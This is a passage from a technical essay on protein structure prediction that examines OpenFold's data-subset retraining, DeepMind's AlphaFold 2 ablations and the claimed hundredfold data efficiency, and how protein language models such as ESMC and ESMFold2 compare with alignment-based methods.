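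Small details of training can also determine whether the network learns at all. DeepMind applied the cap on the frame-aligned point error in a random 90% of training batches. Early in training most errors exceed the cap, so the network learns little from a fully capped batch. Ahdritz and colleagues instead capped 90% of the examples within each batch. Of five runs with DeepMind's method, two learned quickly, two learned late and one never did. All 15 runs with the new method learned quickly.

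### The cost of training

DeepMind trained the network on 128 TPU v3 cores, each processing one crop at a time. The main stage took about a week and fine-tuning another four days, or about 34,000 core-hours in total. The complete system took more computation, because self-distillation requires training an initial network first, and DeepMind trained five final models.

Ahdritz and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s for their replication. Senior and colleagues trained AlphaFold 1's distance network on eight GPUs for about five days, or 960 GPU-hours, and averaged the predictions of four such networks.

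The alignments required far more processing than the training did. OpenProteinSet contains over 16 million of them, and Ahdritz and colleagues estimate that computing them took more than four million hours. These hours are not directly comparable with hours on a graphics processor, but they show how much preparation can go into the data before training begins.

### Retraining on fewer structures

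Ahdritz and colleagues wrote OpenFold because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's trained weights but not its training code. OpenFold has the same architecture, and on 90 domains from CASP15, the 2022 round, it averaged 73.8 GDT against AlphaFold 2's 74.6. It also reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, so short runs were informative and the group could do many of them.

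The OpenFold team wanted to know whether networks like AlphaFold 2 could work for molecules with much less data. The PDB held only 1,664 structures of RNA, for example, compared with about 132,000 unique protein chains. The team trained OpenFold from scratch on random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains, for at least 7,000 steps each. They left out self-distillation because it would have used predictions by a network that had seen the full PDB, giving the model information about structures outside its subset. The test set was nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a continuous assessment of prediction methods.

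| Chains in the training set | Share of the full set | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| About 132,000 | 100% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 64 |

Accuracy declined gradually between 10,000 chains and 1,000. Structural templates made little difference on average, even with the smallest sets.

The near-tie between 10,000 chains and the full set is weaker evidence than it looks. At 128 crops per step, 7,000 steps use about 900,000 crops, enough to train on each of 10,000 chains about 90 times but on each of 132,000 chains only about seven times. The full-data score comes from a longer run of 20,000 steps, but even that covers each chain only about 19 times. A fully trained OpenFold, with self-distillation, scores about 90, and the experiment doesn't show how close a network trained on 10,000 chains could get to that score.

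Scores also vary by chance. In the OpenProteinSet paper, Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 networks on the same PDB data from different random starting points, and after 10,000 steps the networks scored between 84.8 and 88.1. A two-point gap between single runs could therefore be due to chance, but the drop to 64 with 1,000 chains is far too large for that.

A protein structure contains many examples, which helps explain how so large a network could score as high as 64 after training on only 1,000 chains. Chains in OpenProteinSet average 265 residues, and a thousand chains of that length contain 256,000 overlapping ten-residue fragments and 35 million pairs of residues. The network applies the same operations to every residue and every pair, so it can learn a local pattern from one protein and apply it to another. This sharing is part of the architecture and is one way a design can substitute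 for data.

OpenFold learned to predict short fragments before whole proteins, which fits this explanation. At 1,000 training steps, its predictions of ten-residue fragments scored above 50 GDT on average, while whole proteins scored below 10. By 3,000 steps, fragments had reached about 90 and whole proteins about 70. Ahdritz and colleagues note that networks trained this briefly do not learn the rarer local shapes, a shortcoming that overall accuracy does not fully reflect.

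### Training without whole groups of folds

A random subset of the PDB still covers many kinds of protein. To reduce the variety of training structures as well as their number, Ahdritz and colleagues used CATH, a classification of protein domains by shape. Its broadest level, class, separates domains made mostly of helices, where the chain coils, from domains made mostly of sheets, where stretches of chain lie side by side. Classes are divided into 42 architectures, which describe the general arrangement of these parts, and architectures into 1,385 topologies, which also take into account how the chain connects them.

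The researchers set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained networks on all or some of the others. They did the same with five architectures. The table shows how these networks scored on the ordinary CAMEO test set.

| Share of the remaining groups used | lDDT, split by topology | lDDT, split by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| 10% | 67.8 | 62.7 |
| 5% | 56.7 | 58.6 |

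The variety of the training chains affected accuracy more than their number. Training on the 5% topology set, which has about 2,000 chains, gave a score of 56.7, while training on 1,000 chains chosen at random gave 64. The network trained on the 5% set scored close to 60 on the topologies set aside for testing. A network trained on a single protein architecture also peaked near 60 on architectures it had never seen.

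In the most extreme test, one network was trained on about 15,400 chains made mostly of helices and another on about 21,100 made mostly of sheets. Both scored above 70 on domains that combine the two. Their mistakes reflected gaps in their training data. For example, the helix-trained network failed to form proper sheets in TMED1, a human protein made almost entirely of sheets, and put a small helix in their place. Each training set did include some examples of the other kind of structure.

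In *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, Jänes and Beltrao (2024) take these results as encouraging evidence that the architecture generalises to unseen protein families. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that it learns from local patterns in the alignment and the structure rather than from whole folds. The alignments make generalising easier because they contain evidence about which residues touch, even when the fold is unfamiliar. Direct-coupling analysis can find these contacts from an alignment without training on any structures.

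AlphaFold 2's network is also limited in how well it can generalise to new folds when one protein can take several shapes. Bryant and Noé retrained the network after removing alternative shapes from the training data. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), the resulting network, CFold, predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly. It succeeded with small and moderate changes in shape but failed systematically on proteins that switch from one fold to another.

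### The hundredfold claim

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that architectural advances made AlphaFold 2 a hundred times as data-efficient as AlphaFold 1. They base this on the smallest random subset they tested. OpenFold reached an lDDT of 64 after training on that subset, which was 0.76% of the data, whereas AlphaFold 1 had a median lDDT of 62 at CASP13. Jumper credits the training ideas as well as the architecture.

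The factor of a hundred compares OpenFold's subset of 1,000 random chains with its full training set, not with AlphaFold 1's. Ahdritz and colleagues write that AlphaFold 1 trained on over 100,000 protein chains, but Senior and colleagues report 29,427 domains, having kept only one from each group of similar sequences. Jumper's statement that the two systems used the same data is true of the archive they drew on, but not of the number of examples. By Senior's count, OpenFold's subset had about a thirtieth as many structures as AlphaFold 1's training set. This ratio is rough, because one chain can contain several domains and some of the 1,000 chains may be close relatives.

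The two scores also come from different tests, CAMEO and CASP13, which use different proteins. CASP tends to select harder proteins, and one score is a mean while the other is a median. Given these differences, a two-point lead doesn't establish that the 1,000-chain network was better than AlphaFold 1, or even as good.

Evolutionary data may matter more than either of these problems. Ahdritz and colleagues used fewer structures but describe the training as otherwise identical, apart from self-distillation. The small subsets therefore probably kept their full alignments, drawn from billions of sequences in BFD, MGnify and other databases. AlphaFold 1 lacked BFD and MGnify, which together raised AlphaFold 2's score by about six GDT points, so better alignments alone might account for a two-point lead. Ahdritz and colleagues also caution that AlphaFold 2 learns how alignments relate to structures,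 not how single sequences do, and that no one had shown that the architecture works on problems without a co-evolutionary signal.

The amount of computation also differed. Training OpenFold for 7,000 steps should take at most about 4,000 hours on an A100, based on the computing time for the full run. Each AlphaFold 1 network took 960 hours on processors at least two years older. AlphaFold 2 also differs from AlphaFold 1 in its losses, recycling and masking as well as its layers, so the comparison does not show that architecture produced the whole gain.

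Unlike AlphaFold 2, OpenFold's subset runs did not use self-distillation, which probably lowered their scores. The full AlphaFold 2 recipe might therefore be more data-efficient than these runs suggest.

The 10,000-chain result is better evidence for the design. That network trained on about a third as many structures as AlphaFold 1 and scored 81, nearly 20 points above AlphaFold 1's CASP13 median. Differences in alignments and test proteins would have to be very large to explain this gap. AlphaFold 2's design and training almost certainly make much better use of structures than AlphaFold 1's did, but the evidence doesn't establish a hundredfold improvement.

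### Converting accuracy into data

There is another way to express the value of a design, which is to ask how much more data the old design would need to match the new one. In many areas of deep learning, error falls approximately as a power of the amount of data:

E = k N^(−α)

where E is the error, N the number of training examples, and k and α are constants. Reducing the error from E₁ to E₂ through data alone then requires multiplying the data by

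N₂ / N₁ = (E₁ / E₂)^(1/α)

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.15, a value not measured from AlphaFold 1 or 2. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much data. A design that halves the error with the same amount of data would therefore reduce it as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in data.

The result depends heavily on the exponent.

| Assumed α | Data needed to halve the error |
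|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,024 times |
| 0.15 | 102 times |
| 0.20 | 32 times |
| 0.30 | 10 times |

The estimate depends just as heavily on the size of the improvement. With α at 0.15, halving the error twice takes about 10,000 times as much data. If error is measured as the distance from a perfect lDDT of 100, AlphaFold 1's median error was 38 and a fully trained OpenFold's is about 10. That is nearly two halvings, ignoring the difference between the tests.

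OpenFold's scores do not follow a single power law. The error falls from 36 to 19 between 1,000 and 10,000 chains, an exponent of about 0.28, but only from 19 to 17 between 10,000 and 132,000, an exponent of about 0.04. Halving the error would take 12 times as much data at the first rate and about ten million times as much at the second, though the short training runs probably make the curve look flatter than it is. The amount of extra data needed for a given improvement in accuracy therefore varies, even for one architecture.

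The multiplier also depends on which design's data curve one uses. OpenFold's subsets show how far one can cut AlphaFold 2's training data before its accuracy falls to AlphaFold 1's level. Finding how much more data AlphaFold 1 would need to match AlphaFold 2 would require training AlphaFold 1's network on sets of different sizes, which Ahdritz and colleagues did not do. The two multipliers are equal if both designs' errors follow power laws with the same exponent. But AlphaFold 1's alignment statistics leave out some information, and if that loss sets a minimum error above AlphaFold 2's, no number of additional structures would let AlphaFold 1 match it.

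## What the ablations measured

AlphaFold 2 differs from AlphaFold 1 in almost every part, so comparing their scores doesn't show which changes mattered. DeepMind tested the parts by ablation, retraining AlphaFold 2 with a component removed or replaced and measuring how much accuracy fell. Most removals lowered accuracy by only a few points, including the removal of invariant point attention (IPA), the equivariant part of the network, which many people had credited with the win at CASP14.

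### Two test sets and three baselines

Jumper and colleagues scored every version on 87 CASP14 domains, using GDT, and on 2,261 PDB chains, using lDDT. They report each result as a difference from a baseline, the average of three full networks trained from different random seeds. The baseline networks were trained only on PDB structures, so the paper reports self-distillation as an addition to the baseline.

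In the PDB test set, related structures with at least 30% sequence identity cover no more than 30% of each chain. This keeps the network from scoring well by copying a closely related structure, but it also means the test set can't show how useful templates are when good ones exist.

The error bars come from a bootstrap, which recalculates the average on 10,000 random resamples of the test proteins. They show how much a result depends on the choice of proteins, but not how much it would change if DeepMind trained the same design again. When OpenFold was trained 15 times with an identical setup, the results spread over more than three lDDT points. Longer training may narrow that spread, but it is more than half the lDDT scale marked on DeepMind's chart, which runs from −4 to 2, so the ranking of the smaller effects is uncertain.

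### The results

Jumper and colleagues published the results as a chart, without printed values. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Jumper gave approximate GDT figures for three of the versions and said that nearly all the losses were small. The table follows the order of the chart, which appears to run from highest score to lowest.

| Version | What changes | Knowledge of proteins in the part | GDT change |
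|---|---|---|---|
| With self-distillation | Adds training on the network's own confident predictions | Little | Gain, no figure |
| No templates | No structures of related proteins as input | Experimental structures of relatives | No figure |
| No distance task | No side task of predicting distances between residues | Choice of target | No figure |
| No raw alignment | Pair frequencies replace the sequences | Related proteins share a structure | −1 to −2 |
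| No IPA | The network computes the structure directly from the residue vectors | Rigid backbone units, rotational symmetry | −2 to −2.5 |
| No masking task | No filling in of hidden residues | Little beyond the use of an alignment | No figure |
| No recycling | One pass through the network | None | No figure |
| No triangles, biasing or gating | Ordinary attention along rows and columns | Geometry, but none in the gating | No figure |
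| No end-to-end gradients | The error in the final structure no longer trains the Evoformer | None | No figure |
| No IPA and no recycling | Both changes together | Mixed | −12 to −15 |

If the chart does run in order of severity, the single change that reduced accuracy most was removing end-to-end gradients, which deep-learning researchers routinely use to train all the parts of a system together on the final goal. Without them, the Evoformer learned only from its side tasks, such as predicting distances, and the structure module had to work with whatever the Evoformer produced. AlphaFold 1 had a similar division. Removing recycling, another general technique, also caused one of the larger drops in accuracy.

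The triangle result is harder to interpret because the ablated version lacks biasing and gating as well as the triangle operations, and gating has no particular connection with proteins or geometry. DeepMind also kept the pair representation and attention along its rows and columns, so an entry for residues i and j could still receive information from other pairs that include i or j. The drop in accuracy therefore measures the combined value of the triangle operations, biasing and gating, compared with a replacement that still suits a table of pairs.

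Replacing the raw alignment with pair frequencies made AlphaFold 2's inputs more like AlphaFold 1's hand-designed ones and lowered its score by one or two points. The drop may be small because the frequencies still contain the evidence of co-evolution.

### Thirty points and the equivariance claim

AlphaFold 2 led AlphaFold 1 by about 30 GDT points. Removing IPA reduced that lead by about 8%, and removing the raw alignment reduced it by between 3% and 7%. Even removing both IPA and recycling reduced it by at most half. Jumper recalls pointing out to his team that no ablation had brought the network down to AlphaFold 1's level.

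The ablation removed IPA from a finished system, whereas an earlier DeepMind experiment added a structure module to an old one. In his Nobel lecture slides, Jumper describes feeding AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into the structure module in about October 2018. The combination scored around two GDT points below the published AlphaFold 1. The team was encouraged because a network had nearly matched a highly tuned optimisation procedure, but the new module had not improved accuracy.

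Jumper dates DeepMind's equivariant transformer to the same month. The team later tried to improve this part of the system, but this did not make AlphaFold more accurate, so they moved on. He attributes more than 90% of the final system's computation and accuracy to the Evoformer, though he gives no measurement for the accuracy. The 2018 module was an early version that worked from distances another network had produced, so its score doesn't rule out a larger contribution later. But the experiment and the ablation indicate that equivariance alone was not enough for AlphaFold 2's accuracy and that, with recycling in place, most of that accuracy didn't require it.

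The figure of two and a half points may even overstate the value of equivariance itself. IPA also lets residues respond to their positions in space and gives the structure module direct access to the pair representation. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi's review, explains that the pair representation both biases the attention and feeds directly into the update. Removing IPA removes both of these inputs along with the spatial information. To isolate the effect of equivariance, DeepMind would have had to replace IPA with a non-equivariant attention layer with the same inputs.

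DeepMind trained a network with dRMSD, a loss based on distances, instead of the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). The supplement by Jumper and colleagues plots this network's accuracy alongside the discussion of mirror images, but the main ablation chart does not include it. A reader who sees only that chart could easily conclude that the structure module contributed little, but the test removed the module's attention operation and kept its frames and its loss.

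### Two parts that do the same job

Removing IPA and recycling together cost far more than removing IPA alone. If two parts contribute independently, the loss from removing both should equal the sum of the separate losses. The difference is called the interaction:

I = L(both) − L(IPA) − L(recycling)

where L is the number of GDT points lost. Jumper's figures put L(both) between 12 and 15 and L(IPA) between 2 and 2.5. The interaction is therefore between 9.5 and 13 points, minus the loss from removing recycling alone.

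| Assumed loss without recycling | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 7.5 to 11 |
| 4 points | 5.5 to 9 |
| 6 points | 3.5 to 7 |

The interaction would disappear only if removing recycling alone lowered the score by at least 9.5 points. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with Jumper's description of almost all the losses as small, or with AlQuraishi's reading of the chart as showing that a network without recycling performs almost as well as the full one.

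A likely reason for the redundancy is that recycling and IPA both let the network correct a structure it has already produced. Recycling lets the Evoformer do this between passes, and IPA lets the structure module do it between rounds. A network with neither has to produce the coordinates without using an earlier attempt.

Jumper gives a similar explanation for the result. He says the team faced many problems and "solved most of them two ways" because two solutions worked better than one. An ablation that removes one solution therefore leaves the other in place.

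Redundancy also makes it hard to divide the credit between IPA and recycling. At the midpoints of Jumper's figures, removing both loses 13.5 points and removing IPA alone loses 2.25. If removing recycling alone loses 4 points, the value of each part depends on whether the network also contains the other.

| Part | Loss when removed from the full network | Gain when added to a network with neither | Average |
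|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | 2.25 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Recycling | 4 | 11.25 | 7.6 |
| Sum | 6.25 | 20.75 | 13.5 |

Together the parts contribute 13.5 points. Removing them one at a time accounts for less than half of that, while adding them one at a time counts some of it twice. Averaging the two results for each part gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory, and these values sum to the joint value. By this calculation IPA contributes about six points, more than twice the loss from removing it alone. That is only a fifth of the gap to AlphaFold 1, and IPA includes more than equivariance.

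### AlQuraishi's defence of IPA

AlQuraishi calls the IPA result possibly his biggest surprise in the paper. He had expected a network to recognise some patterns more easily in three dimensions, especially those formed by stretches far apart along the chain. Yet a network that did no spatial reasoning after producing its structure was nearly as accurate. He acknowledges that this seems to make much of the research on equivariant networks unnecessary, at least for proteins.

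He nevertheless rejects that conclusion, because IPA looks efficient compared with recycling. Recycling adds as many as 144 Evoformer blocks of computation, while IPA adds eight light rounds with shared weights. If either can largely make up for the absence of the other, IPA achieves a similar result with much less computation.

A reader of AlQuraishi's post objected that the chart shows a considerable drop in lDDT without recycling and little change without IPA. Jumper and colleagues do write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", and removing it comes further down the chart than removing IPA. AlQuraishi's claim that the network loses little accuracy without recycling therefore seems too strong. His argument about efficiency could still hold if the loss were moderately larger than he claimed, because recycling uses so much more computation. But the comparison isn't clean. Each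 extra pass also repeats the eight rounds of the structure module, so a network with recycling and IPA applies IPA up to 32 times.

AlQuraishi also expected spatial reasoning to become more important as researchers turned from single chains to complexes. AlphaFold 3 counts against this prediction because it dropped IPA and predicted complexes more accurately. However, its diffusion module gives the network another way to revise a structure repeatedly.

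### Proteins with few relatives

Average results don't show how much the effect of removing a component depends on alignment depth. Jumper and colleagues break the results down by depth in their supplement, and AlQuraishi points out several large effects in that breakdown. Without the masking task, accuracy falls substantially for proteins with shallow alignments. IPA and recycling also matter most for these proteins, and a network that lacks both does especially badly on them.

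A modest average loss can come from a large loss on a few proteins. Suppose a tenth of the test proteins have shallow alignments, and removing a component lowers the score by 15 points on these and by half a point on the rest. The average loss is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 2 points. A biologist studying a protein with only 20 known relatives would need the component, even though one studying a protein with thousands could do without it.

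The masking task stops helping when the alignment shrinks to a single sequence, because there are no related sequences or correlated columns to use. The task therefore helps most when an alignment contains some evidence about the structure but not enough to make it obvious.

The pattern for IPA fits the idea that a suitable inductive bias can make up for missing information. But the masking task and recycling show the same pattern, and neither puts much knowledge of proteins into the network. General techniques can also help when evidence is scarce. AlQuraishi suggests that the network finds most of the structure almost immediately from co-evolution when the alignment is deep, and relies much more on its later stages when the alignment is shallow. If so, any part that improves repeated refinement should matter more for shallow alignments, whether or not it is specific to proteins.

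### Many medium-sized gains

Jumper compares AlphaFold 2's success to "18 doubles" in baseball, hits that take the batter halfway round the bases. He means that the success came from many medium-sized improvements, with no single decisive one. The number is a figure of speech and not a count of components, but if 18 equal improvements made up the 30-point gain, each would be worth about 1.7 points, close to his figures for IPA and the raw alignment. However, the interaction between IPA and recycling shows that the contributions don't simply add up.

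Jumper makes the same point in his Nobel lecture slides with the answer "All of it", and AlQuraishi's first impression was similar. AlQuraishi jokes that DeepMind said yes to every question about what to include, but adds that the team integrated its ideas unusually well. Jumper's favourite review of the paper described it as six or seven papers' worth of ideas, and AlQuraishi, one of the reviewers, gives the same estimate in his post.

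Small losses in accuracy also look different when expressed as the extra training data needed to make up for them. Suppose the full network averages 85 GDT, leaving an error of 15 points, and that this error falls as a power of the amount of training data. The table shows the extra data needed for three losses, under two assumed values of the exponent α.

| Loss | Error rises from 15 to | Data needed, α = 0.15 | Data needed, α = 0.30 |
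|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 17.5 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 13.5 points | 28.5 | 72 times | 8.5 times |
| 30 points | 45 | 1,500 times | 39 times |

These numbers are illustrative, since OpenFold's retraining experiments did not follow a single power law. But they show why a loss of 2.5 points matters for a system that already makes few errors. The PDB grows slowly, so a design choice that helps only as much as having 1.7 times the data could still save years of laboratory work.

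The ablations thus support Jumper's view that AlphaFold 2 had no single secret. They are weaker evidence that every part mattered, because some effects were small enough to be sensitive to the random seed, and several items on Jumper's list of further ideas, such as relative positional coding and the initial values of the weights, have no separate row on the chart.

### What removing one part cannot show

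The eight single removals and self-distillation are nine on/off choices, which give 2⁹ = 512 possible networks. The chart covers 11 of them. Of the 28 possible pairs of removals, it includes only IPA with recycling. Those two interacted strongly, and other pairs may too. For example, the distance task and end-to-end gradients both train the Evoformer to represent geometry, so removing both could reduce accuracy much more than the separate removals suggest.

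Testing every combination would have been impractical. DeepMind's main training stage took a week on 128 processor cores. If each network took that long, training all 512 one after another would take almost ten years. DeepMind reasonably chose to test a few informative versions, but this leaves most of the interactions unmeasured.

An ablation can also exaggerate a component's value by comparing a carefully tuned network with a less carefully tuned one. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2's settings around the complete design. Retraining without a component lets the remaining parts adapt, but the researchers might have chosen a different network size or learning rate if they had never had that component. Redundancy has the opposite effect, making a component look less valuable than it is, and the published results don't show which effect is larger for most components.

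Ablations also test only the ideas that survived development. Jumper says a machine-learning researcher whose ideas fail nine times out of ten is "a very successful machine learner". A list of the failed ideas would help in judging specialised design as a strategy. If most ideas from biology failed while most general ones worked, AlphaFold 2 would support building in domain knowledge less strongly than its final architecture suggests. DeepMind published no such list, and the one failure Jumper describes in detail, the convolutions in the pair representation, came from computer vision.

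### The missing comparison

Every ablated network was still far from a general-purpose model. They all received information from an alignment, even the one that had only pair frequencies. Each also kept a table of residue pairs, the structure module's frames, and FAPE. The experiments therefore measured how much one specialised part adds to a network that has many others.

To measure the value of the whole design, DeepMind would have had to train a plain transformer on the same structures and alignments, with the same amount of computation and similarly careful tuning. No such run has been published. The ablations were also not designed to hold computation constant. The network without recycling makes one pass over a protein instead of four, so some of its drop in accuracy may come from using less computation.

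For CASP14, DeepMind ran its network with eight ensembles, which AlQuraishi says increased the computation needed for prediction roughly tenfold for what appears to be a very marginal gain. He concludes that DeepMind's strength lay in careful engineering that made brute force unnecessary. But this example concerns repeated predictions by a trained network, so it doesn't show what a plain transformer could have learned with AlphaFold 2's training budget.

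This omission matters most for the half of the 30-point gap that no ablation removed. Parts that every version kept, such as the frames and the pair representation, may account for it. But every version also used much more training computation than AlphaFold 1, sequence databases that AlphaFold 1 lacked, and attention in place of its convolutions. A supporter of the bitter lesson would credit attention and computation, and the 2021 experiments cannot separate their contribution from that of the specialised design.

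## Replacing alignments with protein language models

Every network in DeepMind's ablations received evolutionary information from an alignment. A protein language model can replace that alignment. Researchers train the model on millions or billions of separate protein sequences, with no structures or alignments, and then build a structure predictor that uses its output. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) points out that this shifts much of the computation from building an alignment for each new protein to one long training run. It also moves the evolutionary information from the system's input into its weights.

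### Learning contacts from single sequences

The ESM family, the most widely used protein language models, learn by filling in hidden amino acids. For ESM-2, the software hides 15% of the residues in each sequence, according to *‘Bingo’*, a paper on predicting essential genes. Training then reduces the penalty

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible residues)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct amino acid xᵢ. AlphaFold 2 performs a similar task, but it receives a whole alignment, while a language model receives one sequence at a time.

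In the earlier example of eight related sequences, AlphaFold 2 can fill in a hidden E in sequence 1 because the other sequences show that a K in column 1 goes with an E in column 2. A language model receives only the rest of sequence 1. To predict E with confidence, it must identify the kind of protein from the visible residues, and its weights must already encode the rule that these two positions have opposite charges. It can learn that rule only from related sequences earlier in training, which arrive one at a time among millions of unrelated ones.

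Alex Rives, who leads the ESM project, similarly argues in Latent Space's podcast interview *ESMFold2* (2026) that a network that predicts the results of evolution well must represent the constraints on evolution in some form.

This training includes no contact data, so researchers need a way to extract contacts from the network. One way uses its attention weights, which measure how much each residue draws on every other. *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's slides on the 2026 preprint of the same name, describes one such test. The researchers used 20 proteins to fit a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a pair's attention weights into a probability of contact, and tested it on 20,775. Twenty proteins are far too few to learn protein structure from, so the attention weights must already contain most of the information. The score is the share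 of true contacts among the L most confident predictions for a chain of L residues, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

### ESM-2 and ESMFold

Rives's team, then at Meta, released ESM-2 and the structure predictor ESMFold in 2022. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, by Lin, Akin and colleagues, reports that information about structure emerges in the network as it grows from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The team trained ESM-2 on about 65 million distinct sequences, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*.

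Contact accuracy rose with model size and then levelled off. The version with 3 billion parameters performs about as well as the one with 15 billion, and Yoo attributes the plateau to the limited supply of training sequences.

ESMFold replaced AlphaFold 2's alignment with ESM-2 but kept most of the rest of the design. Bau Lab's *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* describes a stack of 48 blocks with a pair representation and triangle updates, followed by a structure module. That module resembles AlphaFold 2's. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that ESMFold's training structures included about 13 million AlphaFold predictions.

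Skipping the alignment made ESMFold 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2, but it was less accurate, as *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* reports. The gap should be widest for proteins with deep alignments, because AlphaFold 2 loses much of its accuracy below about 30 related sequences. ESMFold, in turn, loses accuracy as its language model's perplexity rises, according to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about hidden residues, where 1 means it predicts each one with certainty and 20 means it does no better than guessing evenly among the twenty amino acids. The same paper also finds ESMFold weaker than AlphaFold 2 on complexes.

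### ESMC and the supply of sequences

In May 2026 Biohub released the successors, ESMC and ESMFold2. Rives's team had by then joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Biohub (2026) reports training ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. The 6.8 billion figure in coverage of the release is the size of the ESM Atlas, a catalogue of proteins that Biohub organised with the finished models.

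By Yoo's count, ESMC had 56 times as many training sequences as ESM-2. About 2 billion came from the Joint Genome Institute's metagenomic collection, 621 million from MGnify and 156 million from UniRef. AlphaFold 2 drew on a similar amount of evolutionary data, since BFD alone groups 2.2 billion sequences.

ESMC has three sizes, and Biohub's *ESMC*, the model card, gives their training computation.

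| Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| 300 million | 1.26 × 10²² |
| 600 million | 2.17 × 10²² |
| 6 billion | 2.37 × 10²³ |

Contact precision rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint, reports an R² of 0.99 for this fit and no plateau for ESMC up to 6 billion parameters. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because precision can't exceed 100%. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the smaller ESMC models match or beat much larger ESM-2 models on proteins from CASP15. ESMFold2's predicted structures also become more accurate as the language model's training computation increases.

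These curves are what one would expect from Sutton's essay. ESMC is an ordinary transformer with no protein-specific operations, and it improved with more data and computation. But ESM-2's plateau suggests that a larger network was not enough without more sequences, and supplying them involved judgement about biological data. Biohub clustered the sequences so that large families would not dominate. It also set the share of metagenomic sequences at 64% for the first million training steps and cut it to 37.5% for the last 500,000.

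### The specialised parts of ESMFold2

ESMFold2 adds a structure predictor to the largest ESMC model, whose weights stay fixed while the predictor trains. The predictor combines the outputs of all the language model's layers into a pair representation. According to Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online*, a vendor's summary of the preprint, a four-layer encoder and 48 further layers then refine this representation with triangle multiplication and small feed-forward networks, without attention. *Biological Molecules as Language*, a news analysis, identifies the design as a Pairmixer, the simplified network that Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tested. A diffusion module in the style of AlphaFold 3 produces the coordinates.

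| | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | ESMFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary information | Alignment | ESM-2 | ESMC, plus an optional alignment |
| Pair representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle operations | Multiplication and attention | Multiplication and attention | Multiplication only |
| Coordinates | Frames and IPA | Frames and IPA | Diffusion |

ESMFold2 also runs the pair representation through the same layers repeatedly, much as AlphaFold 2 does in recycling. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports up to six passes in training and ten for predictions, where ten worked best.

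ESMFold2 has about 6.2 billion parameters, of which 6 billion belong to ESMC, a general model, and roughly 3% to the specialised predictor. The predictor may still account for most of the running time. Neurohive reports that a prediction for 1,024 residues takes 15.8 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 processor, compared with 9.4 seconds for ESMFold2-Fast, which has only 24 of the 48 main layers. These layers are designed around triangles of residues. If the missing layers account for the whole difference, 24 layers take 6.4 seconds and all 48 take 12.8, or about 80% of the total.

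Latent Space's *ESM*, an article accompanying the interview, describes the release as showing that "vanilla BERT-like transformer models" can beat specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3. ESMC is such a transformer, but it doesn't output structures. The system that competes with AlphaFold 3 has a pair representation, triangle multiplication and diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does. Comparing the two systems therefore mainly tests different sources of evolutionary information, and gives little evidence about whether a general architecture could replace the geometric parts.

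### Accuracy with and without an alignment

Biohub's model card for *ESMFold2* describes the alignment as an optional input that improves accuracy on difficult targets. Scores on FoldBench, a benchmark of recent structures, show how much it helps. The first row gives lDDT, and the others give the share of complexes whose predicted interface is acceptable by DockQ.

| Test | ESMFold2, no alignment | ESMFold2 with alignment | AlphaFold 3 with alignment |
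|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | 85 | 89 | 89 |
| Protein–protein | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Antibody–antigen | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Protein–DNA | 80% | 79% | 82% |

Giving ESMFold2 an alignment removes about a quarter of its remaining error on single chains, AlphaFold 2's original task, and brings it level with AlphaFold 3. On protein–protein complexes, ESMFold2 scores three points below AlphaFold 3 without an alignment and three points above it with one. In these results, ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 without an alignment only on antibodies, although Yoo makes the claim without that limit. Neurohive reports both antibody scores with a margin of plus or minus two points, so their ranges overlap.

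ESMFold2 still does well without an alignment when compared with other systems that work from single sequences. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports that Chai-1, another model in the style of AlphaFold 3, scored 81 on single chains and 71% on protein–DNA complexes. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, finds ESMFold2's results for interacting proteins impressive but not very surprising. He told *Scientific American* ("New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins") that Biohub had not compared it directly with some other open-source models that also do well on protein complexes.

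Alignments probably still help because ESMC cannot store its training data in full. It has about two parameters for every training sequence, so it has to compress the data, and it probably loses detail about small families first. A database search retrieves the actual sequences, including those details, which may be most of the available evidence for a protein with few relatives.

More computation at prediction time can also make ESMFold2 more accurate. On antibodies, generating 1,000 candidate structures and choosing the one with the highest confidence score raised the success rate from 49% to 65%, much more than the three-point gain from an alignment. ESMFold2-Fast reached the same 65% with half as many main layers. Generating more candidates uses no additional knowledge of proteins, but it multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

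### The case against depending on alignments

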